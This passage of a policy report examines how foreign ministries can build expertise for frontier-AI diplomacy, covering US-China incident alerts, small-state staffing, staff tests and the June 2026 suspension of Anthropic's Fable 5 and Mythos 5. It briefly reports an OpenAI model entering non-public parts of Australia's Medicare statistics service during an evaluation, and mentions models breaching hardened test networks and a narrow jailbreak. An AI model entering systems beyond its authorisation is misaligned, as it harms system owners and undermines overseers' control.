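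In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. This would hardly have counted as a threat to national security under the original American proposal, but it might have been a serious incident under Bessent's wording. If the model had entered a Chinese health database instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers and would have had to decide quickly whether it was an attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes.

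American and Soviet negotiators dealt with a similar problem in 1971. They agreed that each side would immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. "Unexplained" was a clever choice, since it meant that a government could not wait until it had worked out the cause. A delegation with that precedent and one experienced tester could have asked for something like this:

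- Each government gives notice when a model from its territory acts without authorisation on computer systems in the other country, including during a test.
- The first message goes out within 24 hours of discovery, even if nobody yet knows the cause.
- The message names the model and version, the systems it reached, whether it is still running, and what the developer has done to stop it.
- Each side has a duty officer who can reach its government's testers at any hour, and the two sides rehearse twice a year.
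- An alert is not an admission of fault, and the receiving government keeps it confidential.

None of this would reveal how a model works. The definition leaves out many serious events, such as a criminal's use of a model in a third country, but it covers the case in which silence is most dangerous. The parties could add other cases later.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the channel undefined, because officials can then use it for anything that seems worrying, while a cautious government can use a precise list as an excuse to keep quiet about a near miss. Making the list a minimum and allowing voluntary alerts about everything else would solve this problem. Bessent and He may also have wanted quick agreement on the principle and planned to leave the details to the dialogue, in which case the quality of the people they send to it will matter a great deal.

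### Why the results are thin

There is some evidence that the talks have suffered because diplomats lack knowledge, although this is also the explanation that best suits people who want to train them. The incident channel is the best example, since both governments wanted it and neither had an obvious reason to leave the main term undefined. Experts surveyed by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a July 2026 report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, named lack of technical knowledge as one of the four main barriers to governing AI risks in advance.

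The other three barriers were lack of political priority, lack of legal authority and misaligned interests. A survey also measures respondents' beliefs, which may differ from what held up a particular negotiation. A stronger objection to this explanation is that the two governments that refused to sign in Paris had some of the best testers.

This points to conflicting interests, and public statements from 2026 leave little doubt about them. Kratsios repeated his objection to global governance after the September summit. At that summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, on the same day that Xi called for coordination on its risks. Bessent argues that staying ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators saw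 the American interest in AI talks as a sign of fear that China was gaining the upper hand. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Technical training would not have settled those disputes.

Rivalry can't explain everything. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, yet the two presidents reached their understanding on military AI three days later. They can evidently agree on a narrow point while competing on nearly everything else. Interests can also change when governments learn something. In Paris, Vance had warned against excessive caution about AI. About five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, and the American order on pre-release testing followed in June. The hacking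 results are a plausible reason why the same administration became more interested in testing and alerts, although the timing doesn't prove it.

A more radical explanation is that the wrong people are negotiating. The Bletchley and Seoul summits, where science ministries had the largest role, produced the clearest commitments on testing and thresholds, while the diplomats' dialogue at the UN ended with a summary. The network of testing institutes has meanwhile agreed on a joint guide to evaluations. If governments want usable rules, perhaps testers should write them and diplomats should only arrange the signing.

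The comparison is less fair to foreign ministries than it looks. The two early summits came before the change of government in Washington and involved far fewer countries, so they would probably have gone better whoever ran them. The science ministers also failed to deliver the threshold proposals they had promised for Paris. Testers can agree on how to record the number of attempts, but they can't promise that their government will hold back a model or share one. When the White House wanted British testers to wait their turn in September, the good relations between the two institutes did not prevent it. WAICO exists because a foreign ministry knew how to turn a premier's proposal into a treaty with dozens of signatures.

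Conflicting interests best explain why governments have not agreed on limits on frontier AI, and a foreign ministry can do little about them on its own. A lack of knowledge explains less, mainly why the few things governments do agree on are loosely worded. But a ministry can fix that lack, and loose wording in the terms of an incident channel could matter a lot when someone uses it. The technical bodies should draft the definitions, and someone with political authority has to get them accepted.

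### What unofficial talks add

Scientists, former officials and companies also meet without instructions from any government. Ebner and colleagues call this informal diplomacy, by which they mean flexible, unofficial channels that include people from outside government. They think it can build trust, bring participants' ideas of risk closer together and give them a shared vocabulary, but they don't see it as a substitute for binding rules. A shared vocabulary would be useful to two governments that can't agree on what to call the technology.

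The best-known example for frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and that none should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two months later, the official delegations in Geneva could not agree on a joint statement.

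The scientists had an easier task, because nobody had to carry out what they signed. Their red line on cyberattacks has not stopped anyone, since frontier models can now break into well-defended test networks without help. It also lacked a test for when a developer had crossed it. Red lines were still on the secretary-general's list in Geneva by July 2026, but the meeting in Beijing deserves only part of the credit, because many other people had campaigned for them by then.

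Ebner and colleagues find that cooperation is most feasible in the near future on building capacity, reporting incidents and agreeing on categories of risk, because these require no sensitive technical details. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests that the United States and China could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust may get in the way. An unofficial group could ask American and Chinese experts to decide separately which of twenty past incidents, including the one in Australia, deserved an alert. Their disagreements would show the official negotiators which words needed more work.

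The report's respondents trusted companies least of all the groups they rated, because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency, yet companies hold much of the knowledge. Ebner and colleagues therefore want companies to send people who develop the models instead of relying on policy staff. The suggestion is useful because an engineer can explain why a model left its test environment, whereas a lobbyist may know only what the company has decided to tell people.

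The evidence for informal diplomacy is mostly expert opinion. The report's main case study is Latin America, where no regional framework for AI exists, and its lessons may not apply to talks between two nuclear powers. Unofficial participants may be less independent than they appear. A Chinese professor may need permission to travel, and an American one may be advising a frontier developer.

A foreign ministry can still get good value from these meetings for the price of a plane ticket. It should send the official who will later have to write the clause, with instructions to listen and note useful wording but not to agree to anything.

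## Building capacity in a small or poor ministry

A ministry with a full AI unit can easily send someone to an unofficial meeting, but a ministry that can spare only two or three people for AI may lose half of them for a week to a single trip.

### More meetings than people

In July 2026 the UN dialogue and the AI for Good summit took place in Geneva, governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and the network of testing institutes met in Seoul. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) also lists a new UN mechanism on cyber security, due to meet in New York in July, and talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in September. The General Assembly and the autumn session of the Human Rights Council bring the total to eight events in three months.

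If this pace lasted all year, and each event took one official six days to prepare for, attend and write up, the events would take 192 working days, most of one person's year. The summer is probably busier than average, but the count leaves out regional meetings and the time needed to read test reports.

Missions abroad can take on some of the work. According to the Office cantonal de la statistique (2025), 4,274 people worked in Geneva's permanent missions and consulates in March 2025. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *GI en chiffres* lists 184 states represented there, which gives an average of about 23 people each. The large missions of rich countries pull that average up, and a small state may have only three or four diplomats in Geneva for everything from refugees to trade. In New York, *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, a study of delegations from 1993 to 2016,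 suggests that differences in delegation size are a source of inequality, even though the UN Charter allows each member at most five representatives in the General Assembly.

A ministry with so few people should pick one or two negotiable issues and skip most meetings on the rest. Incident reporting is a good choice for a country without a frontier developer, because a foreign model could still disrupt its hospitals or banks, and negotiating a duty to warn takes persistence more than engineering expertise.

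### Kenya's technology envoy

A small state is usually defined as one with ten million people or fewer, according to PassBlue's *Small Countries Are Crucial for the UN's Long-Term Survival* (2024). Kenya has more than 50 million, but its foreign ministry has far less money than Denmark's or France's. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo special envoy on technology in March 2024. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* describes Thigo's office as a diplomatic mission for emerging technologies, housed in both the president's office and the foreign ministry.

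Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, greatly admires the office, but some of the successes he lists were not its work. Thigo joined the UN's advisory body on AI five months before he became envoy, and the information ministry launched the national AI strategy. The best example of Kenyan diplomacy on the list is a resolution on AI's environmental effects, which Kenya proposed and the UN Environment Assembly adopted in Nairobi in December 2025. It instructs the UN Environment Programme, which is based there, to report on the subject. Kenya chose a forum where it already had influence and a topic that required no knowledge of unreleased models.

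Kenya's main asset on frontier AI safety is its seat in the network of testing institutes, where it is the only African member. Thigo represented it at the launch in San Francisco in November 2024. The technical discussions covered the testing of foundation models and the risks of advanced systems, according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Good relations with Washington probably helped Kenya get in. Seven months before the launch, the two governments announced a partnership that included AI safety and support from the US AI Safety Institute, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-Kenya cooperation agreement on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Upskilling*. Kenya is also useful to the network because few testers elsewhere can judge a model's answers in Kiswahili.

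It is unclear how many people work for the envoy or what the office costs, but its work is spread thinly over many subjects. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) has about 25 items, including meetings on payments, ride-hailing and satellite data, a food trade fair, and a plan to install 3,000 AI chips in Kenya. Only one item, a conversation about a planned prize, is mainly about AI safety. The envoy also met Denmark's tech ambassador that month, and they discussed chips, research, talent, quantum technology and relations with technology companies.

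Safety had become more prominent by September, when Thigo was working on a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and Britain, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Kenya is particularly concerned with protecting children. In August Thigo had said the three risks that most needed attention were loss of human agency, child safety and exclusion, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). These priorities are reasonable for a country where many people use AI and nobody trains a frontier model, but an office organised around them could easily miss a jump in models' hacking ability.

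Thigo reached a frontier developer without a permanent post in California. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a visit to Silicon Valley in July (Lusige, 2026, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*). Two months later, the foreign ministry's principal secretary signed a joint declaration with the company in New York. It covers AI safety and evaluation as well as skills, research, health and education. Kenyan law will govern any use of government data (Capital FM, 2026, *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation*).

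The reported terms don't include access to unreleased models or private test results. Kenya could still use the declaration to ask for a briefing each time Anthropic publishes a system card, which would take the company an hour or two. Elizabeth Kelly, who signed for Anthropic, directed the US AI Safety Institute when Kenya joined the network. Kenya's seat in the network may therefore have been as valuable for the contacts Thigo made as for the technical work.

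Kenya's experience suggests that an energetic envoy can win seats and meetings with few resources. To learn about frontier models from them, the envoy's office would need at least one analyst who works only on that subject.

### Chairing and joining groups

El Salvador, with about six million people, gained a prominent role without a special envoy when its UN ambassador co-chaired the first dialogue on AI governance. Co-chairs hear from every delegation, which gives them more contact with other governments about AI than most countries of that size would otherwise have. They also help to shape the programme and write the summary, while UN staff do much of the organising.

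A co-chair has to stay neutral, because one who pushes a national position soon loses the others' trust. A chair also can't make delegations care about a subject. Before the Geneva session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed six outcomes for the first two dialogues, with a global framework for evaluating frontier AI at the top, but the delegations talked more about other subjects. The proposed framework could still come up again at the May 2027 session. That session will coincide with a UN review of its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, according to Brookings, so a small delegation can cover both in one trip.

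A small ministry needs less time to join a group than to chair one. Singapore's mission in New York has worked for decades to gather resources and knowledge for small states, which cooperate through the Forum of Small States and another informal group. Such groups are better suited to asking for timely warnings or access to models than to settling a compute threshold, because dozens of governments have to accept the wording. Singapore has an AI testing institute in the international network of such institutes, so it could brief the Forum every few months on what the latest test results mean.

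### Sharing the work

The network of cyber and tech ambassadors led by Denmark and Australia gives an envoy from a small ministry colleagues to call. At its annual retreat of more than 30 countries, a newcomer could learn which company staff answer emails and which governments are working on a draft. Members presumably pay for their own travel. A yearly meeting is too infrequent to keep anyone informed about frontier models, so the benefit depends on calls between retreats.

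Regional organisations can use money from members or donors to employ experts whom no single member could afford. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, which gives its members some agreed language to start from. In climate diplomacy, negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn in July 2025 and used AI tools to organise their priorities and look for common ground, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025). A few neighbouring countries could prepare a draft text on AI incidents in the same way before a UN session.

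Universities and foundations mostly provide briefings, contacts and training:

- The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab connects officials with technical experts as well as briefing them. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative calls this support neutral but does not name the Lab's funders on its web page, so a ministry should ask.
- The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) summarises a meeting it held in New York that February, where ambassadors, experts and industry representatives prepared for the UN dialogue.
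- The UN's training institute, UNITAR, runs short certificate courses, and the intergovernmental university EUCLID created a free programme in treaty-making for small states, according to UNA-NYC's *Leveling the Diplomacy Playing Field*.

The treaty course may be the most useful of these to a ministry whose analyst already understands the technology. University partners also tend to offer help in their own specialties, which may not include frontier AI. Kenya's five-year agreement with a group at Stanford's Hoover Institution, for example, begins with monitoring El Niño (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*).

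### How help can steer a position

In January 2026 Thigo's office co-hosted a forum in Nairobi with Microsoft, the Indian high commission and several other organisations. The High Commission of India in Nairobi's *HC's Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (2026) credits one of the co-hosts, Wadhwani AI, with the idea for the event. Thigo's newsletter reported that participants agreed that discussion in the Global South should become less "risk-centric" and turn to practical use. Microsoft sells AI, and India was about to host a summit on its benefits. Many of the Kenyans present probably already wanted this shift, and Thigo's later work on a safety declaration suggests that the forum did not settle Kenya's position. But a ministry that got its only briefing from such an event would hear little about what it could gain from safety talks.

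Free training can have a similar effect. ima.press' *Geneva's AI governance week and the conflicts of interest running through it* summarises the media scholar Courtney Radsch's argument that capacity-building programmes connect developing countries to computing power and models that a few firms already own. Anthropic, for example, has promised training and technical support for teachers, health workers and public servants in Rwanda. This may do a lot of good, but a government whose clinics depend on one company's model has a reason to go easy on that company when discussing limits on AI.

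Governments also attach aims to their help. The United States offers close partners Technology Prosperity Deals, non-binding agreements meant to align technology standards and expand American AI exports, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Munga (2026) argues for one with Kenya in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*. Funders worried about catastrophic risks may instead train officials thoroughly on thresholds and barely mention unequal access.

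A small ministry that refused all such help would have very little to draw on. It should write down its own aims before the first briefing, get a second opinion from someone with different funders, and publish a list of the help it accepts. Outside advisers should not draft the ministry's instructions to its negotiators.

### Three ways to spend $300,000

The nearly $290,000 that the State Department requested for each new civil service post is not the full cost of a posted diplomat, which also includes housing, school fees and flights, but a poorer country pays lower salaries. Suppose a ministry has $300,000 a year. The detailed figures below are assumptions for a middle-income country, and a ministry should replace them with its own:

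- An attaché in San Francisco costs $130,000 in pay and allowances, $90,000 for housing and schooling, $50,000 for a desk in a friendly consulate and insurance, and $30,000 for travel.
- Two analysts at home cost $90,000 in pay and $40,000 in office expenses. The rest goes on 12 trips ($72,000), outside technical advice ($40,000), AI tools and computing ($30,000) and a reserve ($28,000).
- In a regional team of six countries, each keeps $100,000 for a liaison officer at home and pays $200,000 into a pool. The resulting $1.2 million buys attachés in San Francisco and Geneva for $600,000, five analysts for $400,000, and management, computing and travel for $200,000.

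| | Attaché in San Francisco | Two analysts at home | Share in a regional team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | One abroad | Two at home | One at home, plus seven shared by six countries |
| Cost per working day, at 220 days a year | About $1,360 | About $680 | About $630, if members share the team's time equally |
| Best for | Regular contact with developers | Briefs, draft clauses and UN talks | Common positions and more weight with developers |
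| Main weakness | Nobody at home to use the reports | Few contacts in companies | Slow to set up, and members may disagree |

The regional team is better value than it looks from its daily cost, because one brief on a new test can serve six governments. It works less well when two members want different treaty wording, since the same analyst can't advise both in confidence. The pool is also fragile, because one country's departure would remove $200,000, half the money for analysts.

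The plan for two analysts depends heavily on local salaries. If salaries were twice as high, the extra $90,000 would use up nearly all the money for travel and the reserve. The ministry would then do better with one analyst and a larger travel budget, although it could be left with nobody if that analyst resigned.

An attaché in San Francisco suits a country that wants a continuing relationship with several developers and already has someone at home to read the reports. Denmark had enough staff for both. In 2023 it moved its tech ambassador from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen and left an experienced team in California to handle daily contacts, according to its foreign ministry's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*. A ministry with a single post has to choose between San Francisco and home, and Kenya's meeting with Amodei shows that a visit can sometimes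 be enough.

The two analysts are the best place to start for negotiating on safety. One can attend a meeting while the other watches for new results and answers questions from the delegation. If two neighbouring countries each appoint two analysts as well, the six can divide the reading and exchange briefs every week. The three governments can then find out whether they work well together before paying for a shared headquarters.

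## Testing whether the capacity is good enough

A ministry that has paid for two analysts, or a whole division, will want to know whether they are any good. It can most easily report what they did, as Denmark has done in a detailed published list.

### What the Danish office counted

The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador reported on 21 indicators for 2021 to 2023, grouped under *Responsibility*, *Democracy* and *Security*. In the table, an activity is something the staff did, an output is something they produced that others can use afterwards, and an outcome is a change outside the office.

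| Kind | Count | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 12 | 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 11, 15, 17–21 | Bring at least 20 like-minded countries together for security talks with the industry |
| Output | 7 | 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 13, 16 | Contribute at least 10 reports or analyses a year |
| Outcome | 2 | 3, 14 | Change big technology companies' conduct in at least five cases |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. A generous reader could also count the export opportunities in indicator 4 and a place on the UN Human Rights Council's agenda in indicator 15 as outcomes, but that would still leave 17 activities and outputs. None of the 21 indicators mentions AI.

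The supporting evidence is uneven. Under *KPI 4*, the office says it contributed to ten specific export opportunities and investments, but it lists only five achievements. One is a minister's meeting with Atom Computing, a quantum computing company that later put its European offices in Copenhagen. The others are routine coordination with trade colleagues, two events, and speeches that use Danish businesses as examples, though one of the companies named, Klarna, is Swedish. The office cites its annual retreat as evidence of the "stronger transatlantic dialogue" in *KPI 10*, but the retreat began in 2019, so its existence doesn't show that the dialogue grew stronger after 2021.

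The office wrote about 20 diplomatic cables and analyses a year against a target of ten, according to *KPI 6*. This shows that the staff were busy, but not whether anyone in Copenhagen changed a decision after reading their work.

The most valuable indicator is *KPI 3*, on companies' conduct, because Denmark created the post to influence companies. To check it, an outsider would need to know what the office asked for in each case, when the company changed its behaviour, and whether the company had already planned the change. Oddly, the ministry didn't include any case of a company changing its behaviour among the four main results in its 2024 strategy.

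A list like this is still worth publishing because it lets parliament see whether an office kept its promises, and a year without any reports would stand out. But an office could meet all 21 targets without employing anyone who can explain what a frontier model can do. A ministry has to test its staff to find out whether any of them can.

### A blind quiz

Twice a year, without notice, the negotiators and the AI unit answer 20 multiple-choice questions in half an hour. Each question has four answers plus "don't know". Testers from an AI security institute or a university write the questions, and the markers don't see the names. Ten questions cover lasting principles that a negotiator has to understand personally, such as why a failed test proves little. The other ten cover results from the past three months.

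Everyone should get at least nine of the ten principles right, because not knowing even one could lead to a bad clause. The one permitted mistake allows for a badly written question. Officials in the AI unit should also get at least seven of the questions about recent results right. Someone who guessed every answer would do that only about once in 285 attempts, and a higher pass mark could fail officials who missed some results while on holiday.

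Negotiators need a different rule for recent results. They should pass if they give no more than two wrong answers, with "don't know" not counting as wrong. A wrong answer is worse than an admitted gap because a negotiator who is confidently wrong won't ask an adviser. Someone could pass this half by answering "don't know" ten times, which is acceptable if the delegation includes an adviser who scored seven.

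Foreign ministries already test language skills in a similar way. The US State Department grades diplomats' speaking and reading from 0 to 5 and sets a required level for many posts. It is unclear whether any ministry has tested its staff this way on frontier AI.

### Forecasts with a score

Officials who understand a field should be able to say roughly how likely various developments are. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how well they do it. For yes-or-no questions it is

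BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the official gave, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Some tournaments use Brier's original version, which doubles these numbers.

Suppose an official made three forecasts on 1 July 2026:

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
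| By the end of the year, testers report that a model has broken into a hardened network with no planted weakness | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| By the end of the year, the US and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| The UN dialogue in July adopts a binding text on testing | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.66 / 3 = 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 the official would have got by answering 50% every time. About three-quarters of the error comes from the network forecast, where the official underestimated the models. If the official had given 70% on that forecast, the score would have been about 0.09. The mistake would have been forgivable, since the British testers who built such a network were also surprised by how soon models breached it.

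Three forecasts are far too few to judge how well someone forecasts. An official who always says 70%, and is right 70% of the time, can expect a score of 0.21. Luck typically moves that score by about 0.11 in either direction over three questions, but by only about 0.03 over 50. The AI unit should therefore answer about one question a week for a year.

A fixed pass mark would be a mistake, because a unit could reach it by choosing easy questions. Someone else should write the questions, and a junior official should spend an hour or so answering each batch using only past trends. The unit passes if it scores better than both the junior official and 0.25. If the unit has followed frontier AI for a year and still can't forecast better than the official, it is reading the wrong things or not thinking hard enough about them.

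Governments have tried this test more than the others, though with questions about general world events. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with thousands of participants from 2011 to 2015. Britain started an internal forecasting platform for officials in 2020.

### The tracking lag, checked by an outsider

The AI unit can calculate its tracking lag from the dates in its weekly notes, but those notes leave out whatever the unit missed. Once a year, someone from outside the unit should pick ten past events, including a few that never made the news, and compare the date each became public with the date it first appeared in a negotiator's brief. The reviewer should report the median delay and the number of events that never appeared in a brief.

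A reasonable pass mark is eight of the ten within three days, with no omission that affects a text under negotiation. The deadline is short because diplomacy can move quickly. In June 2026, G7 delegates were discussing an American order on AI models within four days of its issue. The pass mark permits two late results to allow for holidays and illness.

Public dates already show a related measure, the time ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took to get access to new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and the agency had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. It got access to Anthropic's Mythos five months after the company announced the first version. Preparing a brief on published results should take much less time than obtaining a model.

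### A negotiation with a surprise

Two teams spend a day negotiating a one-page agreement, for example on a compute threshold. Halfway through, the organisers give both teams two new test reports. One undermines the draft by showing that a model trained below the threshold can do what the parties wanted to prevent. The other is an irrelevant decoy, perhaps a record score in mathematics. Experienced testers then look for ways round the final agreement.

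A team passes if it asks about the test conditions, repairs the clause that no longer works, and doesn't change the text in response to the decoy report. The decoy matters because any team that expects a surprise will be tempted to change something. A team that reacted at random would handle both reports correctly one time in four, and would do so in two exercises with different reports one time in 16.

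Diplomatic academies have run mock negotiations for decades, and researchers have designed role-playing games about rivalry over advanced AI. It is unclear whether any foreign ministry has used a technical surprise of this kind in an exercise and had testers mark the result.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 European governments faced a real surprise. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with weaker safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, 11:21 on a Friday night in Brussels, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It gave no details of the security concern behind it.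 Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Britain knew the most of any European government about these models beforehand, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. On the continent, finance ministers and the European Central Bank had heard in the spring that an earlier Mythos model had found flaws in systems European banks use, but The Next Web reported that no European institution could see the findings.

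Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to learn more, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). After a meeting on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA. Sources disagree about whether the agency got access before the order. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, which relies on Bloomberg, reports that it did. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official said in early June that the agency had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* also reported that the two sides were still working out secure arrangements. Before the order, ENISA had most likely been offered access but had not received it.

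AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that Europe could have seen the order coming, since the previous US administration had already restricted exports of AI chips and put much of eastern Europe in a less favoured group. That was a good reason to have a plan ready, but the date was much harder to predict. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about Fable 5 with senior officials only on 11 June.

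### Who spoke to whom

The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated any relaxation was more likely to apply to everyone.

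The Commission said on Sunday 14 June that it was assessing the effects on European users, and that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also told the Financial Times that it was important to clarify what the American security concerns were (Computerworld's *Efter forbud mod Mythos 5 og Fable 5* (2026)), so the Commission was still publicly asking for the reason five days after the order.

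The G7 leaders were meeting in Évian, France, that week. At the opening dinner, delegates talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about an exception for "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomatic source said these partners could be countries or companies. President Emmanuel Macron then led talks on the idea with G7 leaders and technology executives, and discussed the options with Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). ENISA was due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, a meeting arranged before the order. The following week a senior EU policymaker raised the ban in Washington, and Virkkunen said she had taken it up with the administration herself.

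The talks produced no announced exception for any European country. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of trusted organisations, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day, including in Europe. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to international partners. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 in September, but not to the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

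Several important points are not known:

- whether American officials warned any ally before the order
- what the AI Security Institute had told British ministers about Fable 5, and whether other European governments heard any of it
- whether any AI envoy or tech ambassador took part, since the Europeans named in press reports were mostly leaders and a commissioner
- whether European pressure shortened the ban, given that Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department throughout and American customers had lost access too

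### How the tests apply to June

The quiz would have covered the main technical issue, which was the difference between a universal jailbreak and a narrow one that works for only one kind of request. Anthropic believed the order was based on a narrow jailbreak, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. A European official who understood the difference could have asked the Americans what this method let a user do that GPT-5.5 did not. Without an answer, Europeans could ask for an exception but had trouble arguing that it would be safe.

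Forecasting would have helped a ministry decide where to put its effort. On 19 June AI Frontiers predicted that access would probably return, partly because the order also affected foreign staff whom American developers need. An official who gave restoration by the end of July a 75% chance would have scored 0.06, while one who gave a special exemption for Britain the same chance would have scored 0.56. A ministry with good forecasters might have spent less time on the exemption and more on negotiating terms for next time, such as early notice for allied governments' testers.

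The Commission and the British government would both have passed a test of speed, as they reacted within two days. But this was front-page news that a ministry could hardly have missed, so their quick reaction does not show how soon an obscure test report would have reached them.

The talks between ENISA and Anthropic would make a good script for the negotiation exercise, because the order arrived while the two sides were still discussing access. A well-prepared team would have asked beforehand what happens if the US government intervenes. The players would also need to work out whom to call. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State Department (S&P Global (2026)). European diplomats who began with their usual State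 Department contacts may have been talking to people with little influence over the order.

Scoring well would not have guaranteed a government a better result. Britain's testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch, and Britain still got no exemption. Competence would mainly have helped a government ask better questions and avoid wasting effort. The EU has since tried to improve its position. Its action plan on cybersecurity and AI includes what the head of its AI Office called a "blueprint" for organising access to models, according to IAPP.

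### Early signs of failure

A ministry doesn't have to wait a year for test results to discover that something is wrong. Several problems show within months, and anyone with access to the files can check for them in an afternoon:

- The envoy has no staff. Ask who would write an urgent brief while the envoy is on a plane. If the answer is another ministry, or nobody, the post is mostly for show.
- Briefs quote only company announcements. Take the last ten, leaving aside any written on the day of a release, and count how many cite an outside tester.
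- No technical reader sees draft texts. Find the last draft with a number or a definition in it, and ask who checked it and when. A check after the delegation has accepted the wording is too late.
- Nobody can name the office that decides. For each country that matters, the unit should know who controls access to models and have spoken to that office at least once.
- The briefs never admit a mistake. In a field that changes this fast, a unit that hasn't corrected anything in six months has probably stopped checking.

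A new unit may show one or two of these signs for innocent reasons, such as a delayed security clearance. The lack of a technical reader is the most urgent to fix, because a bad clause may stay in force for years, whereas a weak brief can be replaced the following week.
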